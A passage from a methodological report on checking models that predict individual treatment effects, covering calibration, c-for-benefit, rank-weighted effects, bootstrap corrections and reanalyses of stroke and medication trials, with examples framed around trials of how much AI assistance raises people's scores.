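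If a model multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor, δ(x) is the same for everyone, so no slope can be estimated on this scale. The predicted gains in percentage points still differ from person to person.

The main weakness is that g₀ and g₁ are unknown. Hoogland and colleagues estimate them by fitting a second model to new data, because slopes from resampling a single trial are unstable. If the second model is wrong, the slope will be wrong too. For numerical scores and arms of equal size, the stand-ins average halfway between the true uplift and the uplift implied by the second model. Suppose the true slope is 0.4. If the second model assumes that the AI helps everyone equally, the measured slope will be 0.2. If the analyst reuses the outcome predictions of the model under test, the measured slope will be 0.7, which makes the model look better than it is.

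Hoogland and colleagues also describe a version that needs no outcome models. In a trial with equal arms, the analyst regresses outcomes on half the predicted uplift, with a plus sign for people who had the AI and a minus sign for controls. They used both methods to correct models built on 100 simulated patients. The typical error of the corrected predictions was 0.068 with outcome models and 0.079 without. The simulated outcomes followed a simple formula, which favors the method with outcome models. Hoogland and colleagues expect the method without them to do better when outcomes are harder to model, but note that analysts rarely know which case applies.

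### The best linear predictor and sorted groups

Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogenous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, estimate the slope in a way that remains valid even if the outcome predictions are poor. They split the participants at random, build a model on one half, and fit this regression to the other half:

score = baseline terms + a(D − p) + b(D − p)(S − mean of S) + error

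D is 1 for people with the AI and 0 for controls, p is the probability of assignment to the AI, and S is the predicted uplift. The baseline terms can include each person's predicted score without the AI, which reduces noise. The coefficient a is the average uplift, and b is the calibration slope, which equals the covariance between true and predicted uplift divided by the variance of predicted uplift. In the three-group example, that is 0.006 ÷ 0.015 = 0.4.

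The expression a + b(S − mean of S) is the "best linear predictor" of true uplift, the closest approximation possible by shifting and stretching the model's predictions. b is 1 if the predictions are perfect, and 0 if they are unrelated to true uplift or if everyone gains the same amount. Evidence that b is above zero therefore shows that uplift varies and that the model captures some of the variation.

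Chernozhukov and colleagues warn that using D instead of D − p estimates a different quantity. In the even trial, experienced people score 15 points higher than novices in both arms. Suppose a model wrongly predicts gains of 20 points for experienced people and 10 for novices. Among people with the AI, those with the larger predicted gain score higher, but only because they were better to begin with. If the baseline terms don't account for experience, the regression with D gives a slope of 1.5, although the true slope is zero. With D − p, the same 15-point gap counts positively in one arm and negatively in the other, so it cancels. Efthimiou and colleagues propose a regression that uses D, so their slope is reliable only if the predicted scores without the AI are good.

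Chernozhukov and colleagues also estimate the average uplift in groups sorted by prediction, as in the three-group table, and then compare the characteristics of the most and least affected groups. An analyst of an AI trial could use this to check whether the people who gained most were mainly novices. In one of their simulated examples, the treatment had no effect on anyone, but a machine-learning model still predicted that some people gained and others lost. The sorted-group estimates, which came from the half of the data not used to train the model, were closer to the true effect of zero.

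The result can depend on how the data are randomly split in half, and researchers might unintentionally choose a split that supports what they expected. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure over many random splits and report the median estimate. They also take the median lower limit and median upper limit of the 95% confidence intervals, and treat the resulting interval as a 90% interval to allow for the uncertainty from splitting.

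*Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) gives more methods for sorted groups but warns that machine-learning algorithms can miss differences in effects when there are many characteristics and few participants. Splitting a typical AI trial of 110 people in half would leave 55 to build the model and 55 to test it.

### When the line is right and the predictions are wrong

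If the observed uplifts in the three groups had instead been 0.05, 0.05 and 0.35, the mean would still be 0.15, and the intercept would be 0 and the slope 1. But all three predictions would be wrong, by 5, 10 and 5 percentage points.

Maas and colleagues measure such errors with matched pairs. They plot each pair's observed difference in outcome against its predicted difference and draw a smooth curve through the points. The error at each prediction is the vertical distance from the curve to the diagonal line of perfect calibration. E-avg is the average of these distances, E50 the median and E90 the 90th percentile.

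They also propose two measures of overall accuracy, the Brier score and cross-entropy, which reflect both calibration and discrimination. Each pair has an outcome difference of +1, 0 or −1, and the model implies a probability for each. If the AI participant has a predicted 0.7 chance of passing and the control participant 0.4, the probabilities are 0.42, 0.46 and 0.12. The Brier score is half the sum of the squared errors in these probabilities. For a difference of +1, it is ½(0.58² + 0.46² + 0.12²) = 0.28. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed difference. Here it is 0.87 for a difference of +1 and 2.12 for a difference of −1, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Both measures are averaged over all pairs, and lower is better.

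Maas and colleagues tested the measures in their simulated diabetes trial by distorting the correct model in three ways.

| Model | Mean predicted benefit | E-avg | E90 | Brier score | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.130 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.218 | 0.750 |
| Exaggerates the average effect | 0.209 | 0.078 | 0.116 | 0.221 | 0.777 |
| Exaggerates differences in risk | 0.130 | 0.067 | 0.174 | 0.228 | 0.795 |
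| Exaggerates differences in effect | 0.130 | 0.043 | 0.084 | 0.220 | 0.765 |

Comparing averages would detect only the model that exaggerates the average effect. E-avg and E90 clearly distinguish all three incorrect models from the correct one, but the Brier score barely does because it mostly reflects chance in individual outcomes.

The model that exaggerates differences in risk has the worst E90, Brier score and cross-entropy, even though its predicted benefits had the lowest root mean squared error (0.052, compared with 0.080 and 0.095 for the other two models). This is probably because a pair's predicted difference includes any difference in how the two people would have done without the treatment. Errors in predicted baseline risk therefore worsen these measures, as do errors in predicted benefit.

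Another problem is that distances can't be negative, so chance errors add up instead of canceling, and even a perfect model will appear somewhat miscalibrated in a finite trial. *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Xu and Yadlowsky, 2022) proposes a measure that corrects for this. It defines calibration error as the average squared gap between a predicted uplift and the true average uplift of people with that prediction. In the original three-group example, the calibration error is (0.09² + 0² + 0.09²) ÷ 3 = 0.0054, which corresponds to a typical error of about 7 percentage points. The calibration error is almost the same in the example with a slope of 1.

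To estimate the error, the analyst first gives each participant a score that equals their expected uplift on average. In a trial with equal arms, the score starts from a model's predicted uplift. The analyst then doubles the difference between the participant's actual result and the result predicted for their arm, and adds it for AI participants or subtracts it for control participants. Suppose a model predicts 60 points with the AI and 45 without. An AI participant who gets 70 has a score of 15 + 2 × (70 − 60) = 35, and a control participant who gets 50 has a score of 15 − 2 × (50 − 45) = 5. Random assignment keeps these scores right on average even if the model is wrong, as long as the model was fitted to other participants. The outcome-model method of Hoogland and colleagues can be wrong on average when its model is wrong.

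Xu and Yadlowsky group participants into narrow bands of predicted uplift and multiply each participant's error by the average error of the other people in the same band. Chance errors of different people are unrelated, so their products cancel on average, while an error that the whole band shares remains. Averaging the scores within each band and squaring the band's error would make chance errors look like miscalibration.

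In simulations with 500 participants and a perfectly calibrated model, the true error was zero, but the obvious estimate averaged 0.22. The corrected estimate averaged −0.01 but was still very imprecise. When the model was mildly miscalibrated, the true error was about 0.01, while the standard error of the corrected estimate was about 0.07 with 500 participants and 0.013 with 4,000.

Xu and Yadlowsky advise against testing whether a model is perfectly calibrated, since a model could pass because the trial was small. They suggest choosing the largest tolerable error and testing whether the data rule out anything larger, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the model.

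When effects are small, even a very large trial may not show whether predicted effects are well calibrated. Xu and Yadlowsky tested two models on 320,000 people from an advertising trial, in which ads raised the share of people who became customers by 0.12 percentage points. The better model had an estimated calibration error of zero, but the data could not rule out a typical error of 0.09 points, three quarters of the average effect. The worse model had a typical error of about 0.2 points. Comparing the average predicted effect with the average observed effect would also have revealed that model's error, since its average prediction was almost zero.

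### Ranking in units of uplift

C-for-benefit measures how well predictions rank people, but not how much anyone would gain from using the ranking. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, measure that gain in the units of the outcome. They subtract the average uplift for everyone from the average uplift for the people with the highest predictions. In the three-group example, the difference is 0.06 for the top third, 0.03 for the top two thirds and zero for everyone.

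A rank-weighted average treatment effect combines these differences over every possible share of people. One version, AUTOC, weights all shares equally, which puts most emphasis on the people at the top of the ranking. The Qini coefficient, which comes from marketing, gives larger shares more weight. Both are zero if the ranking is useless or if everyone gains equally. They depend only on the order of the predictions, so correcting the exaggerated predictions in the example would not change them.

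In simulated trials of 400 people, the Qini coefficient was better than AUTOC at detecting differences in uplift when effects varied across the whole population, but AUTOC was better when the treatment affected only a tenth of people. AUTOC therefore seems the better choice for an AI trial that looks for a small group with unusually large gains.

Yadlowsky and colleagues applied AUTOC to two blood pressure trials, with 9,069 and 4,535 patients. They tried five ways of ranking patients and built any new model on one trial before testing it on the other. No ranking was significantly better than chance in either trial. Either the patients' characteristics did not predict who benefited, or even these trials were too small to show that they did.

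The result was clearer in the advertising data, where Yadlowsky and colleagues ranked people by their predicted response to ads and, separately, by how likely they were to visit the website without seeing an ad. Both rankings did better than chance. For website visits, the ranking by predicted response had a higher AUTOC (0.0171 compared with 0.0136), but the Qini coefficients were nearly equal because that ranking was better only at picking roughly the top 10%. The ranking by likelihood of visiting doesn't predict uplift, so there is no uplift calibration to check, but a company with a fixed advertising budget could still use it.

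### The value of following the model

Efthimiou and colleagues use "decision accuracy" to mean a model's ability to identify the people whose gain exceeds a chosen threshold. One of their measures is the mean outcome if everyone followed the model's recommendations, minus the mean outcome if everyone did the opposite. Analysts can easily estimate this from a randomized trial by comparing the outcomes of participants whose random assignment happened to match the model's recommendation with everyone else's.

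Comparing a model's advice with the opposite advice can make the model look more useful than it is. In the three-group example, suppose an employer withholds the AI from the lowest third because the model predicts that they gain nothing. This produces 12 extra passes per 100 people compared with giving the AI to nobody, and the opposite policy produces 3, but giving everyone the AI would produce 15. Efthimiou and colleagues also define comparisons with treating everyone and treating no one, which they consider more intuitive. All of these comparisons rank competing models in the same order.

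These measures are noisy too. When two models were compared on 1,000 simulated patients, the much better one had an estimated advantage of 0.18, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.40.

Whether calibration matters depends on the decision. Suppose an employer can buy AI licenses, and a license pays for itself if it raises a person's chance of passing by at least a certain amount. The table shows the extra passes per 100 staff, net of license costs, when the true uplifts are 0.09, 0.15 and 0.21. Buying no licenses always gives zero.

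| Uplift needed to cover the cost | License everyone | Follow the original predictions | Follow the corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.12 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | −10.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 |

When the cost is 0.05, every group gains enough to justify a license, so an employer who relied on the average would decide correctly and do better than one who followed the exaggerated predictions. When the cost is 0.12, predictions of individual uplift help, and the exaggeration does no harm because it leaves each group on the correct side of the threshold. When the cost is 0.25, nobody should get a license, but an employer who followed the original model would give one to the highest third.

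If the employer has already paid for a fixed number of licenses and only has to decide who gets them, a correct ranking is enough. The size of the gains matters when the employer has to decide how many licenses to buy, or whether the money would do more good spent on training.

Risk assessors also need to know how large the gains are. In the earlier example, a score of 70 indicates dangerous competence and novices score 45 without the AI. A model that predicts a gain of 30 points puts them at 75, above the threshold. If their true gain is 20, they reach only 65, and the assessor wrongly concludes that the AI makes them dangerously competent, even if the model ranks everyone correctly. The predicted score without the AI also has to be accurate.

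Average uplift is enough when one decision applies to everyone and only the total gain matters, such as when a company chooses a single AI tool for all its staff. A decision to release an AI model also applies to everyone, but the danger may depend on who crosses a threshold rather than on the total gain, as in the even and split trials.

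## Simulation evidence on resampling and optimism correction

Without a second trial for external validation, analysts can use resampling to estimate the optimism in a model's c-for-benefit or calibration slope. Researchers can check those estimates in simulations, where they know the true uplift.

### Why models of uplift overfit

A model overfits when its predictions reflect chance patterns in the sample used to fit it. Predicted uplift is especially vulnerable to overfitting because it is the difference between two predictions, one with the AI and one without. Hoogland and colleagues point out in their tutorial that this difference has a larger expected error than a single prediction.

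Suppose a trial has 110 participants, split equally between the arms, and everyone gains 15 points from the AI. Scores vary with a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons that the baseline characteristics can't explain. An analyst fits an ordinary linear model with 12 characteristics and lets each one modify the uplift. In new people, the predicted uplifts would scatter by about 15 points around the truth, so the model would wrongly predict a loss for about one person in six. A model that predicted only scores, with no effect modifiers, would have a typical error about half as large. If true uplift instead varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the "split" trial, the calibration slope in new people would be about 0.5.

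Searching for effect modifiers adds to the problem because the analyst selects variables twice, first those that predict the outcome and then those that change the uplift. Even if none of the 12 characteristics affected the uplift and each divided the participants in half, the largest apparent difference in uplift between two halves would typically be about 15 points.

Analysts often limit overfitting with penalized regression, which shrinks a model's coefficients toward zero. Ridge regression shrinks all of them, while the lasso sets some to exactly zero and so selects variables. Analysts must choose the penalty's strength, usually by checking which value predicts best in held-out data. Hoogland and colleagues warn that this choice matters most in small samples but is also least reliable there.

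### Three ways to correct a score

Bootstrap optimism correction has five steps.

1. Build the model on all participants and score it on them. This is the apparent score.
2. Draw a resample of the same size from the participants, with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
3. Repeat the whole model-building process on the resample.
4. Score the new model on the resample and on the original participants, and subtract the second score from the first.
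5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average the gaps, and subtract the average from the apparent score.

Suppose the apparent c-for-benefit is 0.62. The rebuilt models average 0.64 on their own resamples and 0.57 on the original participants. The estimated optimism is 0.07, so the corrected score is 0.55.

The procedure treats the original sample as the population. But a typical resample contains about 63.2% of the original participants, so step 4 tests each rebuilt model mostly on people whose data were used to fit it.

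The 0.632+ method tests each rebuilt model only on the other 36.8%. Their scores tend to be too low, because the rebuilt model learned from fewer distinct people than the original did. The method therefore takes a weighted average of the left-out score and the apparent score:

corrected score = (1 − w) × apparent score + w × left-out score

w = 0.632 ÷ (1 − 0.368R)

R = (apparent score − left-out score) ÷ (apparent score − score of a useless model)

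A useless model scores 0.5 on c-for-benefit and has a calibration slope of 0. R runs from 0, when there is no overfitting, to 1, when the model's apparent success disappears in the people left out. If the apparent c-for-benefit is 0.62 and the left-out score is 0.56, then R is 0.5, w is 0.77 and the corrected score is 0.57. If the left-out score falls below 0.5, Hoogland and colleagues replace it with 0.5, so that the correction can't go past the score of a useless model. (The formula in their supplement has a minimum where this rule needs a maximum.)

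Efthimiou and colleagues use k-fold cross-validation, which predicts each group's uplift from a model built on the other groups. This is harder to apply in small trials. With 110 participants split into ten groups, each group contains only 11 people, or about five matched pairs. That is too few to calculate c-for-benefit separately for each group, so the analyst has to pool the predictions from all ten groups first.

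Pooling the left-out groups can distort the c-for-benefit. Suppose the model predicts the same uplift for everyone in the left-out group, equal to the average in the nine groups it was trained on. When the left-out group has a high observed uplift, the average in the other nine is lower, so the prediction is lowest where the observed uplift is highest. The pooled c-for-benefit then falls below 0.5, even though the model doesn't rank anyone within each group.

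All three methods require the analyst to repeat every step that used the outcomes, including variable selection and the choice of penalty. Suppose an analyst searches 12 characteristics, finds a chance difference of 15 points for prior AI use, and then runs the bootstrap on a model with only that characteristic. Every resample is drawn from the sample that contains the chance difference, so most of the rebuilt models reproduce it. The correction accounts for the uncertainty in estimating one difference but not for choosing the largest of 12.

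Choosing the penalty again in each resample is slow, because 100 resamples with ten-fold tuning need 1,000 rounds of fitting. A resample can also contain several copies of the same person. If these copies land in both the fitting and the testing groups during tuning, overfitting looks like accurate prediction and the analyst chooses too weak a penalty.

Rekkas, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2022) found in *Individualized treatment effect was predicted best by modeling baseline risk* that the choice between models can also change from sample to sample. In each simulated trial of 4,250 patients, they used a standard criterion to choose among five models of how the treatment effect varied with a patient's risk. In two scenarios where the effect on the odds varied strongly, this method wrongly selected a constant effect in 23% and 25% of trials. An analyst who resampled only after choosing a model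 would not see this instability.

### How accurate the corrected scores are

Hoogland and colleagues tested both bootstrap methods on simulated trials of 500, 750 and 1,000 patients, with 500 trials at each size. The treatment lowered the rate of a bad outcome from about 31% to 20%. Of the two baseline characteristics, one predicted the outcome and the other modified the treatment's effect. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that allowed each characteristic to both predict the outcome and modify the effect, and used 100 resamples for each correction.

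They also tested every model on 1,000 new patients from the same population and on 1,000 from a population in which the treatment worked differently. The table shows the root mean squared error, the typical distance between a model's estimated score and its true score. The c-for-benefit is the model-based version, which needs no matching. The slope figures leave out the most extreme 10% of values.

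| Check | C-for-benefit, 500 patients | C-for-benefit, 1,000 patients | Slope, 500 patients | Slope, 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Optimism correction | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.632+ | 0.039 | 0.025 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| New patients, same population | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| New patients, different population | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

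Both corrections removed nearly all the bias from the model-based c-for-benefit, but neither made it more accurate, because the corrected scores varied more from one trial to the next. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so a score that is 0.02 too high on average with a standard deviation of 0.03 has the same root mean squared error, 0.036, as an unbiased score with a standard deviation of 0.036.

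The result was different for some versions that use matched pairs. With 500 patients, the 0.632+ method reduced the error of the pairwise version from 0.050 to 0.038 and that of the control-matched version from 0.046 to 0.037. Optimism correction did not reduce the error of either version. For the original c-for-benefit, both methods raised the error from 0.036 to 0.041, because that version is slightly too low in new data and this had roughly canceled its optimism before the correction.

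At none of the three sample sizes did either bootstrap method estimate the slope more accurately than simply assuming perfect calibration. The apparent slope is always 1 with this kind of model, so its error of 0.28 is the error an analyst would get from that assumption. In a worked example in the same paper, Hoogland and colleagues prefer the 0.632+ slopes because the method was "more accurate" in their simulation, but their figures show the opposite.

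The corrected slopes also remained too close to 1 on average. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that too few patients were left out. Their estimate of the slope requires separate predictions of each patient's outcome with and without the treatment, which the 0.632+ method gets by fitting a new model to the left-out patients. In a trial of 500, a model with six coefficients is fitted to about 184 people. The method also pulls the corrected slope toward 1 by averaging in the apparent slope, which is 1. If the slope among the left-out patients is 0.4, the corrected slope is 0.51.

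The optimism that remained after optimism correction likely arose because the rebuilt model and the model built on the full sample used data from many of the same people. The two models therefore share some chance patterns, which the calculation treats as real treatment effects. A shortage of left-out patients doesn't explain this optimism, because optimism correction takes its outcome predictions from the full-sample model.

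Hoogland and colleagues conclude that accurate evaluation needs external data. Their simulation supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the external samples always had 1,000 patients. When the original trial had 500, the external check used twice as many people. When both had 1,000, the external check's advantage over optimism correction disappeared for c-for-benefit and almost disappeared for the slope. A trial of 1,000 with optimism correction gave about the same error in c-for-benefit as a trial of 500 followed by an external sample of 1,000, and used 500 fewer people in total.

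Testing whether a model works in a different population still requires new people, because every resample comes from the original population. In the simulation, the external check correctly showed that the models failed in the different population.

Even the smallest of these errors in c-for-benefit is about twice the drop that Maas and colleagues found when they exaggerated how much a treatment's effect varied. They could detect such a small drop because they had copied their matched pairs 300 times to make chance variation negligible.

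### Trials smaller than 500 people

The simulation by Hoogland and colleagues was an easy test. The models used two characteristics, had the correct mathematical form, and used no variable selection, penalty or machine learning. The smallest trial was more than four times the size of a typical AI trial. In a trial of 110 participants, each resample would leave out about 40 people, or 20 in each arm, which is very little data for estimating outcomes with and without the AI.

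Corrected scores would therefore vary much more in a typical AI trial. But the apparent score would also be much more optimistic, particularly if the analyst had searched through many characteristics. Removing that bias might be worth the extra variance. Hoogland and colleagues still prefer a bootstrap correction to the apparent score when no other data are available. Their results don't justify reporting an uncorrected score, though they are a reason to distrust the precision of a corrected one.

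Simulations of model building suggest that small trials also need simpler models. For their tutorial, Hoogland and colleagues built models on 400, 1,200 or 3,600 simulated patients with 12 characteristics and tested them on 10,000 others, repeating each setting 250 times. Penalties improved the predictions, but no method could reliably fit a model with effect modifiers to 400 patients. Even with a penalty and 1,200 patients, such models predicted that the treatment would harm some patients when it harmed nobody.

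Prior knowledge helped more than any penalty. When the researchers limited the possible effect modifiers to four plausible characteristics, the model did better than a lasso that chose from all 12, even though the restriction left out some small real effects. For a small AI trial, this favors naming a few likely effect modifiers in advance, such as experience with the task and prior AI use, though a wrong guess would still make the predictions worse. The restriction could not help in the setting where the treatment had no effect.

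Another way to simplify is risk modeling. In an AI trial, an analyst would first use baseline characteristics to predict each participant's chance of passing, ignoring who had the AI. The analyst would then let the uplift depend only on that predicted chance, so the model has one effect modifier instead of a dozen.

*Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues, 2026) compared risk modeling with a lasso that could use all six simulated characteristics as effect modifiers. The simulation had 25 scenarios at each sample size, which differed in how common the outcome was, how the treatment effect related to risk, and how far the data departed from the assumptions of risk modeling.

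| Patients | Result |
|---|---|
| 500 | Risk modeling had the lower error in most scenarios and tied in the rest |
| 2,000 | Risk modeling was still better in most scenarios, the lasso in some |
| 5,000 | The lasso was better in about half, risk modeling in about a quarter |

When the treatment multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor, the lasso often failed to remove all the false effect modifiers. This may be because Philipona and colleagues chose the penalty that best predicted outcomes, which isn't necessarily the one that best predicts treatment effects. They note that most clinical trials have fewer than 500 participants, so even the smallest size they tested is large for a trial.

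Risk modeling was not the best method in any setting of the earlier tutorial's simulation. The two results seem to conflict because the researchers made different assumptions about effect modifiers. In the tutorial, the strongest effect modifiers had almost no influence on the outcome itself, so a model based on predicted risk could hardly detect them. Philipona and colleagues consider such modifiers very rare in medicine. When they included one in their own simulation, the lasso did better in most scenarios with 2,000 or more patients.

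AI trials could plausibly have effect modifiers of this kind. People who have used AI a lot may get more out of it without being any better at the task unaided. Risk modeling would mostly miss their extra gains, but would work well if uplift depended mainly on skill, as in the split trial.

Rekkas and colleagues examined how flexibly a risk model should let the treatment effect vary with risk, using 648 scenarios with 500 simulated trials each. The trials had 1,063, 4,250 or 17,000 patients, and they tested the models on a simulated population of 500,000. With 4,250 patients and a treatment that changed everyone's odds equally, the typical error in predicted benefit was 0.9 percentage points for a model that assumed a constant effect on the odds, 1.4 points for one that let the effect change linearly with risk, and 1.8 points for one that let it follow a simple curve. When the true effect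 changed linearly with risk, the errors were 2.7, 1.5 and 1.8 points, respectively.

More flexible curves gave lower and less stable c-for-benefit scores in every scenario. Scores also differed little between good and bad models. In one scenario, the constant-effect model had a median score of 0.500, no better than chance, and the best model had 0.530. That gap is barely larger than the typical error of 0.024 that Hoogland and colleagues found with 1,000 patients, so a trial of that size could easily rank the two models wrongly. Rekkas and colleagues made benefit depend on baseline risk in most of their scenarios, which favors the models they tested.

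### How many people an external check needs

External validation also fails when the new sample is too small. *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects* (Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether predicted effects are the right size across their whole range. The analyst sorts people from the smallest predicted benefit to the largest and keeps a running total of observed minus predicted benefit, using the difference between the trial arms to estimate observed benefit. If the model is well calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. If the predictions are too spread out, the total rises and then falls, because the model underestimates small benefits and overestimates large ones. The method avoids the arbitrary groups and smoothing used in other calibration checks.

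Sadatsafavi and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of each scenario. With well-calibrated models and 500 patients, the tests gave false alarms about 5% of the time, as intended. They reliably detected miscalibration with 10,000 patients and detected pronounced miscalibration with 2,500, but often missed it with 500. The researchers warn against treating a high p-value in a modest sample as evidence of good calibration. One version of the test relies on the model's predictions of outcomes without the treatment, and it gave too many false alarms when those predictions were wrong. The other version doesn't use those predictions and was about equally good at detecting miscalibration, but its theoretical basis is weaker.

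Before a trial, researchers can use simulation to work out how many participants they need. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (2026) does this for models that predict outcomes. It simulates the entire model-building process separately for each method, including the lasso with ten-fold tuning, random forests and boosting, because methods differ in how much data they need. Researchers could adapt the approach to predicted uplift, but they would have to assume in advance how uplift varies between people, which is what they want to learn from the trial.

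A single trial may not reach the required sample size. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* (2025) notes that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect an average effect, but predicting individual benefit takes very large datasets. It recommends combining participant-level data from several trials. To do this with AI trials, researchers would need to record the same baseline characteristics and use comparable tasks and AI systems.

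## What happened when these checks were applied to clinical trials

Researchers have tried these checks on several clinical trials, and most of the models ranked patients little better than chance once the scores allowed for overfitting. The third International Stroke Trial, IST-3, is a typical case. Its researchers randomly assigned 3,035 stroke patients to the clot-busting drug alteplase or to a control group, and recorded who was alive and independent six months later. On average, alteplase raised the odds of this outcome by an estimated 13%, but the confidence interval ran from a 5% reduction to a 35% increase. Subgroup analyses suggested that the effect might depend on age and stroke severity.

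Hoogland and colleagues reanalyzed the trial with three models, each using the same four baseline characteristics: age, stroke severity, time since the stroke began, and whether a brain scan already showed damage. A constant-effect model assumed that alteplase multiplied everyone's odds by the same factor. An interaction model allowed the effect to vary with each characteristic. A causal forest, which is a machine-learning method, averaged many decision trees to estimate treatment effects directly.

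All three models predicted outcomes about equally well, with ordinary c-statistics between 0.82 and 0.83, and their predicted risks were almost perfectly correlated. But their predictions of the drug's effect differed. The constant-effect model predicted a similar small benefit for most patients. For 95% of patients, the interaction model's predictions ranged from a 16-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a bad outcome to a 12-percentage-point increase.

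The table gives the original version of c-for-benefit and the calibration slope. Both corrections used 1,000 resamples of the same trial, so the validation was only internal.

| Model | C-for-benefit, apparent | C-for-benefit, optimism correction | C-for-benefit, 0.632+ | Slope, optimism correction | Slope, 0.632+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant effect | 0.488 | 0.485 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Interaction | 0.562 | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
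| Causal forest | 0.538 | 0.486 | 0.536 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

The two corrections give the interaction model similar scores but different slopes, 0.90 and 0.48. A slope of 0.90 would mean shrinking the predicted differences between patients by a tenth, while 0.48 would mean cutting them by about half. The simulations described earlier give no good reason to trust either slope.

One correction leaves the causal forest's c-for-benefit unchanged, while the other lowers it to below chance. This drop is hard to explain, because the forest predicted each patient's effect from trees that had not used that patient's data, so its apparent score should have needed little correction. Across the four versions of c-for-benefit and the two corrections, the forest's score ranged from 0.459 to 0.566.

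The constant-effect model scored 0.563 on the pairwise version with the 0.632+ correction, although it barely distinguishes between patients. This fits the earlier finding that a model can also raise its pairwise score by predicting who would have done well anyway.

None of the models clearly improved decisions. Following the interaction model instead of giving alteplase to everyone would have prevented an estimated 1 bad outcome per 100 patients, with an interval from 5.6 prevented to 4.2 extra. The other comparisons, with treating nobody and with reversing the model's recommendations, were also compatible with no benefit.

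Hoogland and colleagues still see some promise in the interaction model and the forest. For 80% of patients, both models gave the same prediction of whether alteplase would help or harm. The patients predicted to benefit by the interaction model were older, had more severe strokes and started treatment sooner, which fits clinical knowledge. I would give the 80% figure little weight because both models were fitted to data from the same patients, so they would share many of the same chance patterns.

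### Scores on training data and on new patients

In *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects*, Chen, Aebersold and colleagues (2026) had much more data, from two trials of early aspirin after a stroke: the International Stroke Trial (19,435 patients) and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial (21,106 patients). They trained 17 methods on two thirds of the patients in each trial and tested them on the remaining third.

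The table shows some results for the International Stroke Trial, where the outcome was death or dependency at six months. An X-learner models the outcomes in each arm, uses those models to estimate what each patient's outcome would have been in the other arm, and fits a new model to the resulting estimates of the treatment effect.

| Method | C-for-benefit, training | C-for-benefit, test | Pseudo R-squared, test |
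|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest for each arm | 0.972 | 0.491 | −5.86 |
| Logistic regression for each arm | 0.541 | 0.502 | −1.70 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.05 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | −0.01 |
| X-learner with Bayesian regression trees | 0.551 | 0.522 | 0.43 |
| Median of all methods | 0.541 | 0.500 | −1.93 |

The pseudo R-squared compares the errors in a model's predictions with the errors from predicting the trial's average effect for everyone. The analyst sorts patients into groups by predicted effect and measures how far each set of predictions is from the observed effect in each group. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the model did no better than the average. A score of −1.70 means the model's errors were 2.7 times as large as the errors from using the average.

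Of the 16 methods with a pseudo R-squared, 14 scored below zero on the test patients, which means their predictions were less accurate than assuming that every patient would get the average benefit.

The X-learner with Bayesian regression trees did best, but this is weak evidence that it works. With about 6,000 test patients, the typical chance error in c-for-benefit is probably around 0.01, so the best of 17 methods could plausibly reach 0.52 by luck.

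Several signs that analysts often find reassuring did not help. Even simple models predicted outcomes well, and most models' predicted effects had similar distributions in training and test patients. The model-based version of c-for-benefit also barely fell. For boosted trees fitted to each arm, it went from 0.615 in training to 0.613 in testing, while the original version fell from 0.657 to 0.491. This is probably because Chen and colleagues calculated the model-based score from each method's own predicted outcomes, so it did not test whether those predictions were right.

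For external validation, the researchers trained the methods on one trial and tested them on the other, using early death as the outcome. Every method failed, whichever trial it was trained on. Differences between Chinese and other patients can't explain this, because the methods had already failed on new patients from the same trial.

This failure may mean that the methods missed real differences in benefit, or that there was little difference to find. Aspirin prevented about 13 cases of death or dependency per 1,000 patients, an average benefit of 1.3 percentage points. When the test patients are split into five groups, the standard error of the observed effect in each group is nearly 3 percentage points, so differences between groups as large as the average benefit could easily go unnoticed.

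Chen and colleagues' simulations support the same conclusion. Logistic regression recovered the true effects when it had the correct form, while two forest methods did poorly. When patients' characteristics barely modified the effect, the methods failed to capture that modification. So patients may well differ in how much aspirin helps them, but doctors can't use these models to identify who benefits more.

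### When the checks disagree

In IST-3, two corrections gave different answers for the same model. Different checks can also favor different models, as they did in OPERAM, a trial of hospital patients aged 70 or over who had several chronic conditions and took many medicines. In one arm, a doctor and a pharmacist reviewed each patient's prescriptions, and the other arm received usual care. *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* used data from 1,776 of these patients, 340 of whom died, to build a survival regression and a random forest, both based on 12 characteristics that experts had chosen in advance. The results come from ten-fold cross-validation, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

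| Check | Survival regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| C-for-benefit | 0.55 (0.52 to 0.58) | 0.53 (0.50 to 0.56) |
| Calibration slope | 0.45 (−0.43 to 1.34) | 2.77 (1.52 to 4.01) |
| Typical error in predicted benefit, by group | 7 points | 3 points |
| Extra survivors per 100, compared with the opposite advice | 6 (2 to 10) | 4 (0 to 7) |
| Extra survivors per 100, compared with a review for everyone | 2 (−2 to 7) | 1 (−1 to 3) |

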